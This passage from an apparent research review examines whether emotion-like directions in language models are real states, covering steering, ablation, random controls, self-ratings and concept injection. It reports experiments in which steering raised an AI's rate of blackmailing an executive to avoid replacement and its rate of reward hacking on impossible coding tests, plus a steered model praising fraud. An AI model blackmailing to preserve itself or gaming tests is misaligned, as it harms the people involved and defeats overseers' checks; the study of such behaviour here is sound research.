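This probe did not find a lasting state that is linear and present at every token, but the model may still have lasting states of another kind. When a transformer processes a token, each layer stores two vectors for it, a *key* and a *value*, and later tokens retrieve information by matching against the keys. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a character's emotion may persist in these stored vectors, known as the *KV cache*, and enter the activations only when needed. A person's mood could not be stored in quite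 this way, but the effect on behaviour might be similar.

Berg and Kaiser have since shown that such storage can work. They steered seven open models with valence while the models processed passages about different zones, then had the models choose between the zones. In the decisive condition, the models had written all the text without steering, and the researchers injected valence only while building the cache. The visible words were identical, yet the later choices shifted in proportion to the strength of the injection. The effect was nearly absent in a pretrained model and emerged during *direct preference optimisation*, a training stage that teaches a model to favour preferred answers.

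A hidden trace of good or bad can therefore persist and affect what the model does later. In these experiments, however, the researchers introduced the trace and attached it to a passage about a zone. The experiments do not show whether an insult early in an ordinary conversation leaves a comparable trace, or whether such a trace stays attached to the Assistant. A monitor that reads low on "angry" at one token does not establish that an earlier provocation has stopped influencing the model.

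### The objection from affective science

Goldenberg and Gross say that emotion directions fall short of emotions in duration, among other things. In their account, emotions interpret what a situation means for the individual and reorganise processing in response. They think Claude does part of the interpreting, since its readings on these directions follow the emotional significance of a conversation, but little of the reorganising.

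Goldenberg and Gross also argue that a single stable vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like fear, because people seem to assemble an emotion anew each time. The same event can frighten one person and excite another. Brain-imaging studies have not found a distinct, consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, and a review of hundreds of these studies found no brain region that was active consistently and specifically for one emotion.

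This argument is weaker than it seems. The vector for fear is a difference of means, averaged over 1,200 stories, and an average exists however much the individual cases vary. Different frightening situations could therefore produce many different patterns of activation, which may have only a small component in common. One could test this by measuring how much those activations have in common once their shared topic and wording are removed. Much of the variability in the brain studies is also between people, whereas all the readings in Claude come from one network. Finally, any measurement has to be reliable, so it would be odd to count reliability against one.

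The objection from reorganisation is stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues can answer it with their definition of "functional emotions", which requires neither narrowed attention nor a persistent state. They also say that the mechanisms may be quite unlike those in a brain. On that definition, evidence that "desperate" raises the rate of cheating is evidence of a functional emotion, and Goldenberg and Gross are asking for more than the definition requires.

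But if a functional emotion need not last, belong to a particular bearer or change how the model works, then finding one does not show that it does any of these things. A developer who reads that a model is "desperate" is nevertheless likely to assume at least that the state will carry over to the next task.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that a crowd can be afraid collectively, without requiring a body or feelings, because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up for as long as the threat lasts. They would want to see the same kinds of change in a language model, sustained over an episode. Some of the newer results come closer to meeting this standard than the emotion vectors did. Steering along the value direction changes how often a model reconsiders its approach, and with it how long it works on a problem. Valence in the cache affects choices after the words that carried it have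 been fixed. The best candidates for a condition of the system are therefore broad dimensions of good and bad, or of expected success, rather than the 171 finer distinctions with names such as "afraid" and "desperate".

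## Whether the model uses the direction

Steering along the value direction changed how often a model reconsidered its approach. This shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but not that it does so without steering. Researchers often write that a model "uses" a direction, which can mean three different things. The information may be *decodable*, meaning that readings on the direction predict something of interest. Changing the activations along the direction may have a *causal effect* on the model's behaviour. Or there may be *reliance*, meaning that naturally occurring differences in these readings help produce the model's ordinary behaviour.

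A direction can be decodable without affecting the model's behavior, just as a car's fuel gauge predicts when the car will stop, though moving the needle does nothing to the engine. Changing a direction can also affect behavior that normally has a different cause. Pouring water into the fuel tank stops the engine, for example, but cars usually stop for other reasons.

A little algebra separates the claims more exactly. Let $M$ be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model cheats, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. For small changes to an activation $h$,

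$$M(h + a v) \approx M(h) + a\,(g \cdot v),$$

where $g$ contains the sensitivity of $M$ to each number in the activation. Decodability depends on how $h \cdot v$ varies between texts and does not involve $g$ at all. Steering measures $g \cdot v$. Reliance depends on both, because a natural difference of size $s$ in the readings contributes $s\,(g \cdot v)$ to the behaviour. If steering pushes ten times as far as the readings ever move by themselves, its effect has to be scaled down accordingly.

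A direction whose readings separate two groups of texts well may still fail to steer the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart the activations for positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Activations in one model can be thousands of times longer than in another, so researchers usually express the strength of steering as a fraction of the activation's length. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, define steering and ablation as

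$$h_t' = h_t + a\,\lVert h_t \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad\qquad h_t' = h_t - \beta\, Q Q^\top h_t.$$

In the steering formula on the left, $a = 0.05$ adds a vector 5% as long as the activation of token $t$, and a negative $a$ steers away from the concept. In the ablation formula on the right, the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and $\beta$ is the fraction of the activation's component along them that ablation removes. For the activation $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the direction $(1, 0)$, steering with $a = 0.1$ gives $(3.5, 4)$ and full ablation ($\beta = 1$) gives $(0, 4)$.

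Ablation tests whether the model relies on a direction by setting the reading along it to zero, which is not necessarily a neutral value. In the earlier example, where "stubborn" has an offset of 12, full ablation pushes the model's activations 12 units, to a place they never otherwise reach. Replacing the reading with its average over ordinary texts would disturb the model less.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. The model may carry the same information along other directions, or attention may have copied it to a later token before the layer where the ablation takes place.

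### Preferences among 64 activities

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether their emotion vectors affect word choice. They started Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer with "He feels" and steered with each vector. This made the matching emotion word more probable and the other emotion words less probable. When they asked "What just happened?", the steered model did not invent events from the stories used to extract the vectors, which suggests that the vectors contain little information about the plots.

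They then tested the model's preferences among 64 activities, including fact-checking, formatting tables and helping someone to defraud the elderly. They asked which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. From these 4,032 comparisons they computed an Elo score for each activity, as in chess ratings, where a higher score means the model chose that activity more often. The scores ranged from 521 for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack to 2,885 for openly admitting uncertainty.

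In a separate prompt, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words describing the activity. Readings for the "blissful" vector correlated 0.71 with the activities' Elo scores, and readings for "hostile" correlated −0.74. To test for a causal effect, they steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between a vector's readings and preference predicted the size and sign of its steering effect (correlation 0.85).

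The strongest evidence is that the effects of steering match the correlations found in unsteered text. Steering strongly along an arbitrary direction might well change the model's choices too, but we would have no reason to expect those changes to match the correlations.

The 35 results aren't separate confirmations, though, because a single dimension of valence could produce most of the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues had a language model rate how pleasant each emotion is, and the ratings correlated at 0.76 with the emotion vectors' correlations with preference. The experiment is evidence that something like pleasantness, represented at the activity's description, affects the choice, but it provides much less evidence about whether the "blissful" vector has any effect that the "happy" vector does not.

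In the same experiment, the correlation between readings and preference was much the same at all layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones. A researcher with only the correlations could not have told which layers matter.

The strength of the steering makes it harder to judge how much the model relies on the direction. The preference experiment used a strength of 0.5, whereas the published "blissful" readings for the 64 activities range from −0.019 to +0.038. Assuming that these readings are cosines, like those in the study's other tests, the steering strength was almost nine times the width of the natural range. If the effect grew in proportion to the strength, the natural range would account for about 24 of the more than 2,300 Elo points that separate the highest and lowest activities. This estimate is rough, because the effect may level off at high strengths and the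 researchers steered at several layers together. Even so, the 212-point gain from steering does not measure how much "blissful" contributes to the model's usual choices.

Steering at such strengths may also change how the model interprets the activity. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people while they steered with "blissful". At strength 0.1, the model refused. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its answer no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. An activity may therefore rise in the ranking because steering has made the model misinterpret it.

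The preferences are also answers to a question rather than choices with consequences. This matters because *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that the directions that change what a model reports about its risk-taking are largely separate from those that change what it does.

### Blackmail and cheating

Two further experiments used much weaker steering and measured the model's actions. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a company. Alex learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone.

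The other experiment concerns reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes a test without doing what the test is meant to check. The model received seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The model could say that the requirement was unreasonable, or it could notice that the test lists were all regular sequences and use a shortcut formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

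| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail, replacement scenario | Cheating, list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of the "calm" vector increased over the same range. The two vectors are not independent, because "desperate" is among the words that the "calm" vector makes least probable. Steering away from calm is therefore partly steering towards desperation.

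When the researchers steered the model away from calm, it wrote in capitals, and its text included a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it towards desperation, it cheated just as often on the list task, but its text showed no clear sign of emotion. This matters for monitoring, because someone who read only the transcript would not have known that the model had been steered towards desperation.

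Other emotions had less regular effects on blackmail. Steering towards "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, beyond which the rate fell. At 0.1 the model wrote so furiously that it exposed the affair to the entire company and lost its leverage. Steering away from "nervous" raised the rate, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate.

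Valence can explain most of the preference results but not these, because "sad" and "desperate" are both unpleasant and had opposite effects. The happy and sad vectors also serve as a partial control. If any disturbance of this size made blackmail more likely, they should have raised the rate too, but both lowered it. A disturbance might still make blackmail *less* likely in general, for instance by interrupting a long chain of planning. The decreases under "happy" and "sad" would then be little evidence of how happiness or sadness affects blackmail.

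The evidence that the model uses the direction is stronger here than for preferences. A steering strength of 0.05 is about as large as the natural range of the "blissful" readings, so it is not far outside what the model might produce without steering. However, the researchers steered throughout the scenario, and high natural readings may occur at only a few tokens. Unsteered readings were also consistent with the steering results. Readings on "desperate" were higher on the versions of the blackmail scenario that produced more blackmail, though there were only six versions. On the list task, they rose with each failed attempt and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

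Steering away from "desperate" comes close to testing whether the model relies on the direction when it cheats, because it reduces the component that might be contributing to the cheating. However, it may push the reading well below its ordinary level and produce a calm state that would suppress cheating whatever its usual cause. A more direct test would be to replace the reading on "desperate" just after a failed attempt with its value from before the failure, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If cheating then became as rare as in runs without repeated failures, the rise in the reading would be part of the reason why failure leads to cheating.

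### What a random direction would have done

In the formula at the start of this section, a random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions has a typical effect of $a \lVert g \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. This effect is small, but it grows with the steering strength. In the relief-button experiment, randomly steered models also chose more harm than unsteered ones, so the effect can be large enough to mislead. A steering result should therefore be compared with results from random directions at the same strength.

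Comparing a direction with random directions helps show which effects of steering are specific to it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed a direction for "unknown" from questions that a model could and could not answer correctly. In three models, steering towards it turned 18% to 44% of uncertain wrong answers into abstentions, as expected, compared with 1% to 9% for a random direction. Among questions that the model had answered wrongly but sometimes got right, steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers. Random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections are little evidence that steering helps the model retrieve a fact. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that the answers were nearly tied and that any small push could change which one the model gave.

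The simplest control is matched to the real direction by length, but two directions of the same length can disrupt a model to very different degrees. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested difference-of-means steering against three controls: random directions of equal length, directions extracted from the same examples with shuffled labels, and, most strictly, directions scaled to change the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The real directions moved the targeted behaviours by 0.124 on average, while all three controls moved them by close to zero, so neither length nor general disruption can explain the result.

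None of these controls tests whether the direction changes the behaviour itself or only the form of the answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested this by reversing which answer letter stood for which choice. Relative to random directions of equal length, the average standardised effect was 4.94 with the original letters and zero with the reversed ones. The effect should have stayed the same if the direction changed only the behaviour, and reversed if it changed only the letter. If both contributed about equally, they would cancel out after the reversal and give a result near zero. The preference experiment with 64 activities is better protected against this problem because every pair appeared in both orders.

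A direction that passes every control may not be the only one with its effect. An older forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reports finding 1,558 mutually perpendicular vectors that each made a small Qwen model with 2,048-dimensional activations write code. Suppose that one direction normally controls whether the model writes code. The squared cosines between that direction and the 1,558 vectors can add up to at most 1, so a typical vector has a cosine of no more than about 0.025 with it. Nearly all of the vectors must therefore work in some other way. This result fits the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone cannot single out one steering vector.

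### Removing emotions from a sentiment classifier

Controls for ablation are harder to match because how much an ablation removes depends on the activations. Removing $r$ random directions from a $d$-dimensional space removes about $r/d$ of the activation's squared length. Directions computed from real texts usually lie where activations vary or have a large constant part, so removing $r$ of them takes away far more. If the model then does worse, the cause may be the size of the change rather than the emotion.

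Khan and colleagues tested two small Qwen2.5 models on deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative. They extracted directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, from labelled online comments. Since each direction contrasts one emotion with the others, the eight span seven dimensions. Khan and colleagues compared removing these seven dimensions with removing seven random directions, which they drew 50 times.

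They then repeated the comparison, lowering $\beta$ for each tweet until the emotion ablation changed the activations by as much as the random ablation did.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared length removed, emotions | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Share of squared length removed, random | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Accuracy lost, all of the emotion component removed | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
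| Accuracy lost, random directions removed | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Accuracy lost, emotion removal scaled to match random | 3.17 points | 1.56 points |
| Excess over random after matching | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

When both the number of directions and the size of the disturbance were matched, the excess was 2.39 points in one model and 1.10 in the other. Matching only the number of directions would have given an excess of about nine points in each model.

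The smaller figures also need careful reading, because matching removed only part of the emotion component. The disturbance grows with the square of $\beta$, so the average shares in the table imply that matching removed about 41% of the component in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. The matched test shows whether a disturbance along the emotion directions does more harm than an equal disturbance elsewhere, not how much accuracy the model would lose without the component. Measuring that loss would mean removing the whole component and comparing the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing other directions along which real activations are equally large. Khan and colleagues list such data-aligned controls as future work.

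The effect was also inconsistent across datasets. On sentences from film reviews, the excess losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, with and without neutral-text cleanup, and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study tests several things together. All four effects on tweets remained statistically significant after the correction, two of them narrowly, but none of the four on film reviews did. A stricter set of intervals excluded zero only for the smaller model on tweets. They call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had looked at the same tweets in earlier stages.

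The effect is probably not specific to emotions. For the tweets, the emotion directions together contained 57% to 67% of the squared length of a direction computed from positive and negative labels, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. Removing joy and anger therefore removes much of what distinguishes a positive tweet from a negative one. With the whole component removed, the models still classified about 78% of the tweets correctly, so they must also have used information outside it.

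Khan and colleagues' steering results show that cleanup can determine whether a direction passes a random control. They combined the eight directions into a valence direction and measured how far it moved the models from "negative" towards "positive". In each model, cleanup removed a single component that accounted for more than 99% of the variance on neutral texts. At a strength of 0.05 on tweets, the raw direction moved the larger model's log-odds by 0.28, while the strongest of 50 random directions moved them by 0.59, so the raw direction looked no better than chance. After cleanup, the valence direction moved them by 1.21, close to the 1.31 of the direction computed from sentiment labels.

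### The best probe is a poor lever

Researchers sometimes establish that a direction has an effect and then take readings with a different direction for the same concept. Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment suggests that this is risky. They did not compare only a difference of means with a trained probe, but constructed a continuous range of directions between two such extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

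$\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, this variation hardly matters and $w_\lambda$ points along the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the formula gives less weight to numbers that are noisy among texts with the same label. In the earlier example, an activation consists of $s + n$ and $n$, and the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. If the noise has a variance of 1, then $w_\lambda \propto (1 + \lambda, -1)$. As $\lambda$ falls from a very large value to 0, the direction turns from $(1, 0)$ to the noise-cancelling probe $(1, -1)$.

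The experiments used three models from different developers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. They compared directions by steering with each one at the same level of side effect, measured by how much the intervention changed the predicted next word on 200 neutral sentences. This prevents a direction from scoring higher merely because it disturbs the model more.

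Detection worked best when $\lambda$ was near the average variance within a group, with scores between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was at least ten times higher, which brings the direction closer to the difference of means. This held for both concepts in all three models, and at 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

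The best probe steered truthfulness only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of means. It steered sentiment about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. This advantage mostly disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker took readings and steered on the same texts, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

They explain most of the pattern with one assumption, that the behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along the difference of means. The relative effect of a direction is then

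$$\frac{S(w_\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu),$$

where $a_\lambda$ is the strength at which the direction reaches the permitted side effect. The best probes have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allows them to push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. For truthfulness in the Qwen model, the formula predicts 0.33 and the measured value is 0.25. It is less accurate for the Gemma model, where it predicts 0.33 and the measured value is 0.64.

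If steering with a probe's direction fails, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because most of the added vector may lie in the part of the probe that cancels noise. Successful steering with a difference-of-means direction also doesn't validate the readings of a probe with the same label, because the cosine similarity between the two directions may be only 0.3.

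Sadeghi and Becker found that the difference of means was clearly worse than a probe at detecting truthfulness and sentiment from readings at the last token. The two methods tied in AxBench, where many concepts were close to single words and the comparison used the highest reading in each text. For a named state that depends on the whole situation, a probe may be better for measuring the state and a difference of means better for steering the model.

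The split also appeared when they carried directions from one model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral texts. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases. The 12 cases involve only three models, and the map fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral ones, so part of the loss may come from the map.

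### One direction with four effects

All of these tests assume that pushing further along a direction produces more of the same effect. Hewitt set out to show that this assumption can fail completely. He used gradient descent to fit a single vector $v$ and four strengths, which set the length of the push. At each strength, the vector steers a language model towards a different one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three.

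In another experiment, he fitted two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task. When he added both, the model did a third, unrelated task instead. Together, the experiments contradict both parts of the claim that features behave linearly.

Such behaviour is less mysterious than it sounds, because the layers of a network contain units with thresholds. Let $[x]_+$ be $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The combination

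$$[x - 1]_+ - 2\,[x - 2]_+ + [x - 3]_+$$

is zero up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$, and is back at zero from $x = 3$ onwards. If $x$ is the length of the push, this group of units responds only to a middle range. Several groups with different ranges could give one direction several effects. Similarly, $[x + y - 1.5]_+$ stays at zero for a push of 1 in either of two directions but responds when both occur together.

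Gradient descent may find vectors that have nothing to do with how the model represents the tasks, because it searches for any vector that achieves the stated goal. A difference of means, by contrast, summarises activations that the model produced while it read real texts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) fitted a vector to make honest solutions more probable and reward hacking less probable. That vector could likewise reduce cheating without being connected to why the model cheats.

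Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than a fitted vector. He argues that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that fitted vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He thinks anyone who considers the distinction essential should define naturalness and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that such a definition may exist, and that his experiments do not rule out that some directions behave linearly. He objects to relying on linearity without testing it.

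His point about steering quality does not settle the question for measurement, because a vector can steer the model well without being anything the model produces by itself. A steering change could be counted as natural if ordinary texts produce readings of the same size along the same direction. The test for Hewitt's vector would be to run the unsteered model on the four tasks and check whether its activations lie at the four fitted strengths. If they do, the linear picture is wrong about how the model represents these tasks. If they don't, the experiment shows how the network responds to activations that never normally occur.

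The same definition would also count against some experiments with differences of means. At a strength of 0.5, the "blissful" vector lies far outside the range of readings on the 64 activities, and the loss of the activity's content suggests that the model had stopped treating it as a stronger version of the same feeling. The "angry" vector is less clear. As its strength increased, its effect on blackmail rose and then fell, but the transcripts became steadily angrier, so the emotion may have kept growing even when the effect on blackmail did not. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to vary the strength within the range of natural readings and measure the state and the behaviour separately at each step.

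## Whether the model's own reports and other readouts agree

Researchers need a second measure besides the direction to measure a state separately from the behaviour it may cause. The easiest is to ask the model how it is doing. Other methods turn activations into readable text. Any of these measures adds less evidence if it could be wrong for the same reasons as the direction.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. Suppose a reading is high in 80% of the cases where a state is present and in 20% of those where it is absent. A high reading then multiplies the odds of the state by 4. If a second measure has the same error rates but errs independently, two positive results multiply the odds by 16. If the second measure simply repeats the first result half of the time, they multiply the odds by only

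$$\frac{0.8\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8)}{0.2\,(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2)} = \frac{0.72}{0.12} = 6.$$

A self-report may simply repeat the reading it is compared with, because the activations behind the reading also produce the words of the answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it say "love". The model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, even though the model has not monitored that state.

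Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report internally, without the model inferring the state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation *of* the state, not from translating the state directly into words. Lindsey does not directly demonstrate that models meet this last condition.

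### Asking a model to rate itself

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, examined what a model's numerical ratings of itself measure. They studied four states: wellbeing (sad or happy), interest (bored or interested), focus (distracted or focused) and impulsivity (planning or impulsive). Eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user.

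To find a direction for each state, the researchers had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions. They took the difference between the two groups' means and divided each component by its within-group variance, which gives noisy components less weight.

Martorell and Bianchi then checked the directions without using any self-reports. In the first check, a judge model saw two answers to the same message, steered in opposite directions, and chose the one that better expressed a state such as happiness. Its accuracy ranged from 63% to 97% across the 32 combinations of model and state, with a median of 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, the researchers told the model to be as happy as possible, for example, and removed the instruction after it answered but before taking readings. The readings differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations,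 and significantly for 31. A direction that tracks cheerful wording rather than happiness could pass both checks, and Martorell and Bianchi accept that they may be measuring expressed emotion.

After every turn, they asked the model to rate, for instance, how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". They left the question and answer out of the rest of the conversation. Instead of sampling one digit, they computed the average digit

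$$r = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p(d),$$

where $p(d)$ is the model's probability for digit $d$ among the ten digits. This registers small shifts that a single digit would hide.

The table shows how strongly the ratings varied with readings taken at different points. Each number is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, when the reading is one standard deviation higher. Each range covers the averages for the four states.

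| Where the researchers took the reading | Association with the rating |
|---|---|
| Average over the response before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Start of the answer to the rating question | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Start of the answer to a question about the last response's length | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Start of the answer to the user's real next message | −0.02 to 0.04 |

The model's rating tracks the reading taken when it gives the rating much more closely than the reading taken from the response being rated. Even in the pairs with a significant positive association, readings before the question explained only 2.0% of the variance in ratings on average, compared with 13.6% for readings after it. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the readings for all three fell.

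Asking for a rating also moved the readings, typically by 3.1 standard deviations from their values after the user's real next message. The question about length moved them just as far. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking displaces the state, but the readings may instead measure something different at that point. Sofroniew and colleagues found that readings just before an answer track the coming reply, which here is a single digit. Martorell and Bianchi also note that a reading at this point may partly represent the rating, which would inflate the association between the two. Either way, the rating is a poor measure of the state before the question.

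However, steering along a state's direction changed the model's rating of that state as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs, by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. The two smallest Llama models were also steered along 20 random directions, and four of the eight effects of steering along a state's direction were larger than those of every random direction.

But the ratings hardly distinguish one state from another. A rating was most strongly associated with its own state's reading in only 9 of 32 pairs, and picking among the four states at random would give 8. The sizes of the associations did favour the matching state slightly more than in a shuffled control. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating followed the reading for interest (0.77) far more closely than the reading for wellbeing (0.10). The models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the user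 (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44).

Larger models were no better at tracking the state before the question or at telling the four states apart. The study used one wording per state, tested models compressed to 4 bits, and did not let the models reason before answering. Much larger models might do better. Martorell and Bianchi point out that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5 also compared self-ratings with emotion probes, but only after the question, and found moderate correlations at most.

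### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows what the right self-report would be. *Concept injection* gives researchers a known answer because they add a concept's vector themselves, then test whether the model detects it. Lindsey computed vectors for 50 random words and told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its network. A trial counted as a success if the model coherently reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named that concept correctly.

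Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The deployed Claude models reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. Random vectors had to be much longer to have any effect, and the model still detected only 9 in 100.

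Detecting that a concept has been injected and identifying that concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. The ranges in the table cover the different injection layers.

| | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
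| Reports an injected thought | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Names the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| Reports one when there is none | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that are "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

If the models could sense the content of the injection, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, but "apple" was the most common wrong guess whatever the concept was. Right answers also came later in the response than wrong ones. When the researchers steered Qwen only during the prompt, it still detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in a later layer. This suggests that the model often names the concept because steering makes it more likely to talk about that concept, as in the "love" example.

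The wrong guesses tended to be pleasant, calm and concrete words, even when guesses of "apple" were excluded. A model that invents an answer about its own state may therefore make that state sound better than it is.

Testing whether a model detects injected thoughts requires stricter controls than counting false alarms. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to report that another model had received a thought as to report that it had received one itself. In 29% of trials at one of the better layers, it said that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection at the better layers.

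*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers an explanation based mostly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features promote the default answer "no". Others respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress these features, which lets the model answer "yes" without identifying the concept. The pretrained model reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not one had occurred, so it could not distinguish the two cases. In an OLMo model, the ability appeared during direct preference optimisation, the stage at which valence in the cache also began to affect choices.

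Training can also suppress reports. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A denial may therefore partly reflect a learned habit of denying inner states. In a related result, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that when a gate inside the model was switched off, supplying information about an injection's position did not restore the model's ability to report it.

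Correct reports may also require less access to the model's own computation than they seem to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations on one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. Early in pretraining, a linear probe found the sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. But the probe reached 37.2% even before training, with random weights. The architecture itself therefore carries a trace of the disturbance forward, and a model could learn to read this trace without access to anything else about its own computation.

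### Injected pain that the models do not report

Most injected concepts in these experiments are nouns such as "bread". Ferrara asked the same question about the pain direction from the relief-button experiment. He steered five configurations of Llama and Qwen models with it while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

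His controls build on *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), his earlier framework for such tests. In the most important control, the model receives its own altered answer without any steering. If the model called itself stupid in that answer, the text alone could lead it to report that something is wrong, so reports suggest internal access only if they outperform this *text-only* condition.

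The models almost never identified a steered state unless they could also identify it from the text alone. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were tested on 108 combinations of configuration, emotion, wording and strength. In 106 of those combinations, restoring the steered state never produced a correct answer that the text alone had not produced. The 32-billion-parameter model did not name pain in any of its 2,880 steered trials.

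The information was still present at the point where the report begins. A probe there distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone. In four of the configurations, Ferrara also trained a small add-on to report the state, using transcripts with identical text in every condition. With the add-on, the models named the injected emotion correctly on all held-out tasks, so they could carry the information into a report but did not do so without training.

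Steering was left on during the question and the report, in case the models needed to be in the state while answering. At about the strength of the original study, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At two and a half times that strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself. But under the same steering, it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages by someone else, so the first figure alone could be mistaken for a report of pain.

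Injected fear and sadness affected the models' self-reports more than pain did. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered model attributed the injected emotion to itself more often than to the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 percentage points. The negative result for pain is therefore not due to a general failure of the questions, though the models are small compared with current ones.

### Descriptions written from activations

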